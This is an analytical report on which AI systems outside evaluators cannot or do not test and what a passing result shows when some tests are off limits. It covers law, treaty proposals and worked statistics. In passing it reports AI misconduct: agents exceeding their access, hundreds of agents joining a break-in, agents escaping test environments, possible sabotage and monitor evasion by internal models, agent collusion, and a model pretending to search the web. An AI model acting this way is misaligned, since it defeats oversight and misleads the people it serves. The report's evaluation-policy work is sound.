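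Defences that protect a whole platform also get little attention. Suppose a criminal splits a cyberattack into 40 harmless-looking requests and sends them from ten accounts. A test of the model would show that it answers each request, as it should. Any weakness is in the software meant to detect that the accounts are working together. To test that software, a researcher needs accounts that the company doesn't recognise as hers, so special access would spoil the result. She would also have to break the terms of service, and Brundage and colleagues think the lack of a safe harbour may be the main obstacle to this kind of work.

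The review can't prove that a test never happened, because most evaluators work under confidential contracts. Where there was no published evidence, Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they know the field well but could also gain from more auditing. Their account is still plausible, since a developer that did well in an outside review of its safety culture would have good reason to publicise it.

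They also knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. China restricts sending some kinds of data abroad, the United States has its own restrictions, and neither country is keen to give the other's experts access. Outsiders can test Chinese models more easily once the weights are public, as METR has done with DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Models used only inside a developer

A developer may use a model for months before customers see it, and some models never go on sale. Staff may let such a model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. If it sabotaged that work or evaded the software that monitors it, a test of the public product might not reveal the problem.

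Outsiders have only recently begun to examine developers' internal models. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside tests of any model take place through an API. Their examples include METR's work on the best internal models at four developers, published in May 2026, four months after Brundage and colleagues described outside scrutiny of internal systems as rare. METR's work was an advance, but it covered only those four companies at one point in time. Its first two embedded assessments, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were narrower still.

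No law prevents a developer from letting outsiders test an internal model, so the gap exists mainly because developers control access. They have some reason to be careful, since an unreleased model is among their most valuable secrets. Cost is less of an obstacle here than for most other designs, because each developer has only a few leading internal models and a small team can learn a good deal about one of them.

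### Unfinished models

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside evaluators often test one made shortly before release. No one seems to have a good count of how often they get several from earlier in training, but most developers allow only short testing periods, which suggests that this is uncommon.

Earlier checkpoints can show bad behaviour that the finished model hides, and they can do damage themselves. The OpenAI agent that exceeded its internet access in September 2026 was still in training.

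If a developer saves 20 checkpoints and a team needs a week to evaluate each one thoroughly, evaluating them all would take 20 weeks, and the model would probably be on sale by then. It would be faster to run automated tests on every checkpoint and have people examine the two or three with odd results. This would work best late in training, because a model that has only learned to continue text can't reliably follow instructions, and evaluators would learn little from giving it a test designed for a chatbot.

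Evaluators need the developer's contractual permission to see a model's checkpoints, and even with permission they would need better tests for the early ones.

### Versions without safeguards and modified copies

Outside evaluators sometimes test models without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite work by METR and SecureBio on versions with no refusal training or protective filters. The evaluators needed the developers' cooperation, because only the developer of a closed model can supply such a version.

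Open-weight models present the opposite problem, because anyone can remove their safeguards through further training and anyone can test the result, but there are far too many results to test. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, many of them modified copies of a few popular ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating leading AI models. If 300 of them each tested models one at a time, spending 20 business days on each, testing two million would take more than 500 years.

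Automated checks could cover many more models, but they would find only what somebody had thought to look for. Taking the original model and trying to make the most dangerous possible copy is more practical. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open model, by training it further to increase certain dangerous abilities. Outsiders commented on drafts of the risk assessment and recommended changes, which is useful but is not the same as running the tests themselves.

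The result of a deliberate misuse test covers many copies of an open model at once, provided that nobody later finds a better training method or better data. It is less informative about accidents. For example, a hospital might train an open model on medical notes and unintentionally weaken its refusals, and the test wouldn't show how often that happens.

The law is a minor obstacle for most modified copies. The main exception is output that is itself illegal, such as child abuse imagery.

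### Groups of agents

An AI agent can take actions, such as sending emails or buying goods, as well as answer questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, or 56 per cent. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

Missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, because companies may keep results private. The index describes single products, and much less is known about what happens when products interact. Thirty agents can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. A purchasing agent that behaves well with one supplier's sales agent might reveal its budget to another supplier's agent, or agree with that agent on a price that harms both their owners.

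Nearly all the agents in the index depend on models from three families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This makes testing somewhat easier, because an evaluator could start with combinations of these three families instead of 30 products. It also means one weakness could affect many products at once.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hundreds of OpenAI agents joined, showed why evaluators need to test agents in groups. Testing one copy alone could have shown whether it was able to hack, but not how readily it would join in once other copies had started.

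This gap exists mostly because testers lack methods for evaluating groups of agents. It is hard to define a fair sample of possible groups, or to decide which agent is to blame when several contribute to a failure. If the agents belong to different companies, contracts may also require a tester to get permission from each company.

### Specialised biological models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help design medicines but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Many would do very badly on a general test of ability because they can't hold a conversation.

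Schemes built around the most capable general models can miss dangerous specialised ones. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that a specialised model could fall outside this definition and still be dangerous in its own field, and they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

Reliable figures on how often outsiders test biological models are hard to find, but the best-known outside tests in biology are mostly of chatbots. Lack of permission can't be the main reason for this focus, because the developers of many biological models publish the weights.

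Checking a model's designs is harder. Software can predict whether a protein will fold properly, but the prediction may be wrong. Finding out whether a redesigned virus spreads more easily would require making it, which would be dangerous and very likely illegal outside a few approved laboratories. Researchers can use harmless substitutes. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used models of this kind to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the designs worked. This shows what the method can do with a small, well-understood virus, but it is weaker evidence about viruses that infect people.

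The early stages of a test therefore go undone mostly because nobody is required to do them, while safety concerns and the law both restrict the last stage.

### Military and classified systems

Secrecy law excludes most outsiders from classified systems. An evaluator with a security clearance may be able to test one but generally can't publish what she finds, so public sources don't show how often such tests happen.

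Some government testers are fairly independent of the people who use the systems. The Pentagon's operational testing office is separate from the army, navy and air force and reports to Congress, though in 2025 the defense secretary ordered a cut of about half its staff. The government can also bring in specialists from another department, as it did when the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude for nuclear knowledge.

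Tests of a public product are a poor replacement for tests of a restricted version. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers and said that they refused less often when working with classified material. That change is reasonable for intelligence analysts, but a refusal rate measured on the public Claude doesn't apply to the version they use. Anthropic said the special versions had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but outsiders can't check this.

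### What European law covers

Statutes that regulate AI leave out several of these designs. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and most research and testing done before a product goes on the market. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the civilian use.

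The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (calculations such as a single multiplication). The European Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations. Developers must evaluate models in this class, including by trying to make them fail.

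A threshold of this kind is easy to apply but only a rough guide to danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than half the European figure, although it was close to the best models of its time. Brundage and colleagues write that developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. A threshold that counted only early training would miss both.

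The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if a developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts, demand access through an API or to the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. This is a stronger power than any outside evaluator has under a voluntary agreement, but the Commission is not required to test every model.

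It is debatable how far the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Its duties mostly apply to models on the market. The Act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses of ordinary models but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A start-up with billions in investment but no sales could train a very large model without needing an audit.

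From 2028 each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure that it does. The auditor must describe every departure from the law in a report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done can be penalized up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

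The audit checks whether a developer kept the promises in its own framework, and doesn't test the model itself. Suppose the framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The auditor would check that the developer ran those tests, and might criticise them if they were obviously careless. If the framework doesn't cover groups of agents, the developer could pass without anyone having tested a group. A developer may therefore find the audit easier if it promises less.

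A bill published by the New York State Senate would address part of this problem. It would require an outside verifier to report whether a developer had followed its framework and where the framework needs more clarity and detail. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were permissible. This would at least expose vague promises, but the verifier still wouldn't have to test a model.

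SB 315 does apply to models that never go on sale, because the framework must cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that developers must also send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state would therefore receive developers' own assessments of their internal models, but not measurements by outsiders.

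The definition of "catastrophic risk" also narrows what a developer has to look for. It covers only single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged 200 people to harm themselves, each in a separate conversation, would probably fall outside the definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. That exclusion would leave out much military use.

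Biological models are also likely to fall outside the Illinois law. Training ESM3, a 2024 protein model, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the Illinois threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Tests that nobody requires and tests that the law forbids

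Testing a system that these statutes don't cover is usually still lawful. The AI Act excludes military systems, but a defence ministry can still hire evaluators to test them, and a start-up below the Illinois revenue threshold can let anyone test its systems. Few of the tests discussed here would be crimes if the system's owner agreed to them.

| Design | When the law could stop a test | Main reason outsiders don't test it more |
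|---|---|---|
| Models used only inside a developer | Rarely | The developer controls access |
| Training checkpoints | Rarely | Access, time and a lack of suitable tests |
| Versions without safeguards | When the output is illegal | Developers seldom share them |
| Modified copies of open models | When the output is illegal | There are too many |
| Groups of agents | When an owner hasn't agreed | Methods are poor |
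| Biological models | When the test needs a dangerous organism | Nobody has to test them, and software checks prove little |
| Military and classified systems | When the tester has no clearance | Secrecy |

A safe harbour would do little to get most of these designs tested. It would help a researcher who wants to attack a chatbot's safeguards, but it wouldn't give her access to an internal model or a way to measure how 50 agents behave together. A duty to provide access would help with the internal model, and research funding would help with the agents.

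### A proposal to ban building

Some campaigners want governments to stop developers from building the most dangerous AI systems. A 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide moratorium. Two years later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced a much more detailed draft. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction.

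The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly fewer than some near-leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer used only approved techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval. Inspectors would also monitor large collections of AI chips.

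People could keep using most existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that already exceed the limit, and the draft would let developers train these further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

Most evaluation would remain legal under these rules. For example, an evaluator might train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens to test whether it can relearn a dangerous skill. By the usual estimate, this takes about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a two-thousandth of the amount that would require approval.

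An evaluator might have more trouble with the draft's research ban. If she discovered a training method that made an old model much more capable, her discovery could count as prohibited research, and the draft forbids countries to help publish or teach such work. Countries would have to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. These rules would keep the method from people who might misuse it, but other evaluators might not learn that their tests had underestimated the model.

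The draft would also let an international technical body require evaluations of any model trained within the limits, mainly to learn whether the limits needed to change. The body's own staff would carry out the tests, and governments might receive a summary. The director could release details if this might reduce the chance of human extinction. Independent evaluators have no role in this part of the draft, so the public could end up knowing less about permitted models than it does now. However, non-disclosure agreements could not stop a whistleblower from reporting a violation.

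The technical body could approve exceptions to the ban for "safety evaluations" and other activities its director considers safe. These could include training runs above the limit, but the United States and China could each veto them. The draft doesn't say what a safety evaluation would involve. Training a model slightly over the limit might qualify, but anyone who accepts the reasons for the treaty probably couldn't consider it safe to build a superintelligence in order to test it.

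Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their plan. The plan is still useful for considering what evaluators could learn about a system that no one would be allowed to build.

### How nuclear states manage without full tests

Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits. The later effort to end all nuclear explosions is a closer comparison for the evidence lost when testing is restricted. The United States stopped full tests in 1992, after more than 1,000 of them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It has never entered into force, but most countries have signed it.

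American weapons scientists now assess old warheads without full nuclear tests. They take some apart to look for damage, test components such as detonators, and fly missiles with dummy warheads. They also run experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. They combine the results in computer simulations, which they check against records of past nuclear tests. Every year the heads of the weapons laboratories report whether they think a full test is necessary.

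Simulation works best for nuclear weapons similar to ones that have already been tested, because a simulation of a very different design would have no full test to confirm it. Designers can respond by staying close to tested designs, and the American plans for a new warhead, the W93, rely on such designs.

The MIRI draft would forbid new AI designs and permit most tests of existing systems. This is almost the reverse of a nuclear test ban, which lets states keep their weapons but denies them one kind of evidence, partly to discourage new designs. Under either, evaluators would have to judge an unfamiliar system from components, simulations and older related systems.

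AI researchers would be in a weaker position than weapons scientists, who have a theory of how a bomb works and a thousand explosions to check it against. Scher and colleagues say nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, so their draft limits the amount of training rather than the resulting abilities.

### Whether a ban removes the need to test

The argument for banning a system instead of testing it is that nobody needs to know how it would behave if nobody builds it. Scher and colleagues also argue that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A failure during a test would then be catastrophic, so testing would not be a sensible way to learn about these problems, however much access evaluators had.

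A ban could also improve the tests of permitted systems. Evaluators now get a few days or weeks with a model that its developer soon replaces. If the leading models stayed the same for ten years, evaluators could study them thoroughly and repeat each other's tests.

The objection is that somebody might cheat by using hidden chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in around a week. At that rate, 1,600 chips costing about $50 million would reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in around a week and 10<sup>26</sup> in about two years. Even if other governments discovered the chips, they might not know what the resulting model could do.

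Better training methods would make the problem worse by letting smaller runs produce more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If secret research kept up that pace, in a little over four years a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. The treaty's research ban is supposed to prevent this, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to enforce against a few people with ordinary computers.

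Nuclear history partly supports both sides. The Hiroshima bomb was of a type that nobody had fully tested, and South Africa later built six weapons without a full test. A violator can therefore be dangerous without evidence that its weapon works. But other countries could estimate what those weapons would do, because the physics was well understood. They could also detect a full test from far away by its seismic waves. Training an AI system produces no such signal, although a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide.

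The official tests in the MIRI draft would supply some of the missing knowledge. The technical body could measure how abilities grow between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, then estimate what a violator would get from 10<sup>26</sup>. It could check this method by using results from small models to predict the abilities of the largest ones already in use. If the predictions were correct, governments would have some reason to trust the estimate for 10<sup>26</sup>; if not, they would know that they couldn't judge a violator's system from permitted ones. Even correct predictions would be weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would be much further from any system on record.

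Governments could go further and build a few forbidden models in a secure facility. Biodefence laboratories do something similar when they keep small amounts of a dangerous germ to develop vaccines against it. The argument is strongest for a model only slightly above the limit, because a violator would probably build that first and defenders would need to know what it could do. The argument weakens as the model becomes more capable. Someone might steal the model, rivals might suspect that the programme was a cover, and the model might escape. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 were much less capable than the systems the treaty is meant to prevent.

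The treaty's conditions for lifting the ban raise the same difficulty. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest is that researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Researchers would have to build that record on permitted models, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable ones, so even a perfect record might leave out the failures that matter most.

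## What a good result shows when some tests were off limits

Evaluators of permitted systems face a milder version of this difficulty. They have to judge from the results they have how a system would have behaved in the tests they could not run. Two worked examples with invented numbers show how much the missing tests can matter.

### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose an evaluator tests Penny, the bank's chatbot, in 300 independent, typical customer conversations, and none produces a harmful reply. The evaluator's contract bars testing conversations in which Penny makes payments, and these make up 10 per cent of real use.

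If Penny gave harmful replies in 1 per cent of the conversations the tester could run, the chance of 300 in a row without a harmful reply would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result less likely. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate in the tested conditions is no more than about 1 per cent. For any large number of trials without a harmful reply, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

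She has learned nothing about payments, so in the worst case Penny fails every time it makes one. The upper bound for all use is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

With 3,000 clean trials the bound would be 10.09 per cent, and no number of trials could bring it below 10 per cent. If the bank instead let her test half of the payment conversations, and she drew her 300 trials from the 95 per cent of use then open to her, the bound would fall to 5.95 per cent. Wider permission would therefore lower the bound far more than running ten times as many trials would.

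*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that, in general, a clean result in one set of conditions puts no upper limit on failures in another unless the evaluator assumes some link between them.

The trials also have to be independent. Evaluators often write several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. Suppose Penny's evaluator used ten versions of each of 30 requests, and the correlation between versions was 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Her 300 trials would then count as about 158 independent trials, and the bound for the tested conditions would rise to roughly 1.9 per cent.

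### How a pass changes the probability of danger

An upper bound describes the worst case, but someone deciding whether to release a system may want to know how likely the system is to be dangerous, given that it passed.

Suppose testers receive 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous, each in one way. The permitted tests can reveal the danger in only half of those 100, and they catch 90 per cent of the dangers they can reveal. Safe systems always pass. The tests therefore catch 45 dangerous systems, and the other 55 pass along with the 900 safe ones. A system that passes has a 55 in 955 chance of being dangerous, or 5.8 per cent.

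| Coverage | Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems that pass | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Half | 45 | 55 | 5.8% |
| One fifth | 18 | 82 | 8.4% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |

To get a general formula, let *p* be the probability of danger before testing, *d* the share of covered dangers that the tests catch, and *c* the coverage. A dangerous system fails only if the tests cover its danger and also catch it, which has probability *dc*. It passes with probability 1 − *dc*, so the share of all systems that are dangerous and pass is *p*(1 − *dc*). The safe systems, a share of 1 − *p*, all pass. Dividing the dangerous passes by all the passes gives:

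*p*(1 − *dc*) / [*p*(1 − *dc*) + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *dc*) / (1 − *pdc*)

Improving the permitted tests can't make up for low coverage. With half coverage, even tests that caught every danger they covered would lower the probability only from 5.8 to 5.3 per cent.

The detection rate of 90 per cent also needs evidence. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the tests on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often they detect it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

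Real tests sometimes also fail systems that are safe, which makes a pass less reassuring. If they wrongly failed 20 per cent of the safe systems, only 720 safe systems would pass, and with half coverage the probability of danger after a pass would be 7.1 per cent. If safe and dangerous systems pass a test equally often, the result provides no evidence of whether a system is safe.

### Estimating coverage

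A developer can sample Penny's records to estimate what share of its real use involves payments. Estimating what share of the possible dangers the tests cover is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Statisticians have a partial solution, first developed for counting species. A naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect to meet new ones. Similarly, if 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 20 in 1,000. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this method to estimate how much of a system's real use involves situations with too few examples.

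A developer that keeps checking such an estimate may stop testing when it happens to be low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised an upper bound that stays valid no matter when the developer stops. They tried it on records of nearly 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge had described the failures in those sessions, and a program had sorted them into 538 kinds. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent.

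The method works even when the mix of test conditions differs from real use, as long as the evaluator knows by how much. It gives extra weight to conditions that appear too rarely in the tests. But a forbidden condition never appears, so correcting for it would require dividing by zero. The method can therefore show that the permitted tests are close to exhausted, but it can't measure what would happen under the forbidden conditions.

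Few existing tests look for unexpected dangers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, and only two searched for entirely unforeseen ones.

### When the untested conditions are the most harmful

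The calculation for Penny counts every conversation equally, which is a serious weakness if the forbidden tests concern rare but terrible outcomes. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that self-harm appears in about 0.05 per cent of messages in a public collection of chats. If an evaluator could not test those messages, her upper bound for all use would rise by at most 0.05 percentage points, even though the failures she missed might be fatal.

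Forbidden tests are likely to cluster where harm is greatest, as with abuse images, dangerous pathogens and nuclear secrets, because the severity of the harm is often why the law forbids them. The pattern is weaker for terms of service, which also obstruct tests for milder problems such as bias.

Permitted tests can also fail to cover severe harms. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to state falsehoods, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. But the benchmarks were public and mostly tested general knowledge and reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about developers' private tests.

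Public tests have improved since then. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, including a group on loss of control. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found none that tests how failures spread from one agent to another.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out with lawful tests. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but 29,956 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 items.

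### Inferring from substitute tasks

When evaluators aren't allowed to test a dangerous task directly, they can use a substitute task instead. The usual argument is that a model that could do the dangerous task could also do the substitute, so a model that fails the substitute can't do the dangerous task either. Passing the substitute doesn't show that a model can do the dangerous task, because the model may still lack something that task requires.

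The substitute must therefore be no harder than the real task and require no skill that the real task doesn't. Simulated cyber ranges without defenders often meet the first condition, so failure on one is more informative than success. The trial with 153 beginners showed that a harmless laboratory task is less clear-cut, because it may be easier than the real task in some respects and harder in others.

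*Safety Cases* (2024) lists further conditions. The model must fail the substitute even after training meant to help it succeed, and that training must reliably bring out whatever ability it has. The model must also remain unable to do the task as its developer modifies it. The testers must be about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm. If attackers know an easier route that the testers missed, a model could fail every substitute and still be dangerous.

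Evaluators can check some of this by predicting results in conditions they have not yet tested, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests. But when the real task is forbidden, they can check their predictions only against the most similar permitted task.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well tests predict behaviour in real use. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They then compared the rates of bad replies with those in real use after release.

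When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92 per cent of cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in only 54 per cent, little better than chance. The percentages are rough because the comparison covered at most nine kinds of content per release. It is also a slightly unfair test of the difficult prompts, which OpenAI uses to stress-test models as well as to forecast ordinary behaviour.

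Even the realistic method sometimes failed badly. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model.

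### When the developer chooses the tests

A developer that decides which tests to allow may choose those it expects its model to pass. Suppose it opens eight of ten risk areas to outside testers. If those eight areas contain 80 per cent of the likely dangers, the formula gives a 3 per cent probability that the model is dangerous after a pass. But if the developer suspects where the model is weak and keeps those areas closed, the open ones might contain only 40 per cent of the likely dangers. The probability would then be 6.6 per cent, although the testers' report would look the same.

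Direct evidence of how often developers do this with safety tests is hard to find. The closest evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and submit only their preferred version's score. In a simulation, trying ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

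The same selection could make a safety result misleading. If a model gives a harmful reply in 1 per cent of conversations, it has about a 5 per cent chance of giving none in 300 test conversations. If its developer tests ten equally unsafe versions, each in the same way, the chance that at least one gives no harmful replies is about 40 per cent. Someone who saw only that version's result would be far too confident that it was safe.

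Developers have a stronger reason to look for a model's weaknesses in safety tests than in public rankings, because a dangerous flaw can harm their customers and lead to lawsuits. This incentive may affect their private tests more than those they open to outsiders.

### What can fill the gaps

Related tests that are permitted can recover some of the missing information. In the example with 1,000 systems and half coverage, suppose 15 of the 50 systems with an untestable danger fail a related test. Then 40 dangerous systems pass instead of 55, and the probability that a passing system is dangerous falls from 5.8 to 4.3 per cent.

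The figure of 15 is hard to obtain because only testers with permission to run both kinds of test could find it. Public data can also help outsiders who can't see a company's records. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a close decision.

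Monitoring after release can also cover conditions that evaluators could not test. Penny's customers will have the payment conversations that were off limits to the evaluator. If the bank reviews a random sample of 3,000 of these conversations and finds no harmful reply, it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful replies in payment conversations is at most 0.1 per cent. The bound for all use then falls from 10.9 to 0.91 per cent. Because this bound combines two estimates that could each be wrong, its confidence level is only guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent.

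Some failures may appear only through monitoring after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. But monitoring detects a failure after a customer has suffered it, so it suits mistakes the company can correct, such as a wrong payment. It is a poor way to discover that a model can help someone make a weapon. A gradual release limits the damage, but nobody can monitor most copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

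### Whether a missing test counts against a system

A missing test is not in itself evidence of danger. With no coverage at all, the probability that the system in the example is dangerous stays at 10 per cent. Penny's bound of 10.9 per cent means the evaluator can't rule out failure rates up to that level, but the true rate may be close to zero. If only 1 per cent of systems were dangerous to begin with, one that passed with half coverage would have about a 0.55 per cent chance of being dangerous.

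Whether a missing test is evidence of danger depends on why it is missing. A criminal ban stops tests of safe and dangerous systems alike, so a test missing for that reason is not evidence either way. A developer's refusal may be more informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and developers refuse tests for 60 of those but only 180 of the 900 safe ones. A system whose developer refuses then has a 25 per cent chance of being dangerous (60 in 240), up from 10 per cent. If developers refuse for reasons unrelated to danger, such as protecting trade secrets, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

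How much coverage is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. By Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous system would be 20 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the probability of danger is no more than about 4.8 per cent (odds of 1 to 20). In the example, a pass with full coverage meets that standard and a pass with half coverage doesn't. If release would be only ten times as bad, the limit is 9.1 per cent, and even one-fifth coverage is enough. At 100 times as bad, the limit is just under 1 per cent, so even a pass with full coverage falls slightly short, and the developer would need better tests or another kind of evidence.

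## How evaluation programmes report their scope

Readers can make these calculations only if evaluators report which tests they ran, which they left out and why. A report that says only that a system passed looks the same whether the tests covered all the likely dangers or one-fifth of them.

### What a reader needs to know

A result describes one system under one procedure, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit, takes this as the starting point for a working group on biological evaluations. To judge a result when some tests were off limits, a reader needs to know:

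- the exact model version, its settings and tools, and which safeguards were on
- the evaluators' access level and how long they had
- their methods, including how hard they tried to get the model to succeed or misbehave
- which tests they left out, and the reason for each omission
- any substitute tasks, and how these differ from the real ones
- who reviewed the text before publication, who could change it, and what they removed

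Why a test was omitted matters because, as the worked examples showed, a developer's refusal can be evidence of danger, while a criminal ban is not. An evaluator may also have had complete freedom and not thought to mention it, so "the developer placed no limits on our methods" is worth stating in a report if it is true.

Small omissions can mislead too. In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory knowledge, that it had rewritten from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The new version is harder because a model can't guess from a list of answers. A reader who didn't know about the change might compare o3's score with older scores on the original test and conclude that o3 was weaker than it was.

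### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in AI models. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, nonprofits, universities and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria and covers only benchmarks, so it isn't sufficient for red teaming or trials with people. A grader gives a developer's report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Information that the developer has published elsewhere doesn't count, because readers should find all the evidence in one place.

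Several criteria on scope require the developer to identify the exact model version and describe the safeguards that were active during the test. Reporting only results with safeguards on makes the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a jailbreak. If the developer used only some of a benchmark's questions, it must give the size of the full set and explain how it chose the ones it used. It must also state how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

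For full credit, a developer also has to say which scores would be evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before running the test. In an invented example of good reporting, a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model can't solve laboratory problems like an expert, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it can. The developer in the example also reports that about 30 per cent of the questions concern techniques most attackers would not need, so readers can judge how closely the test resembles the real danger.

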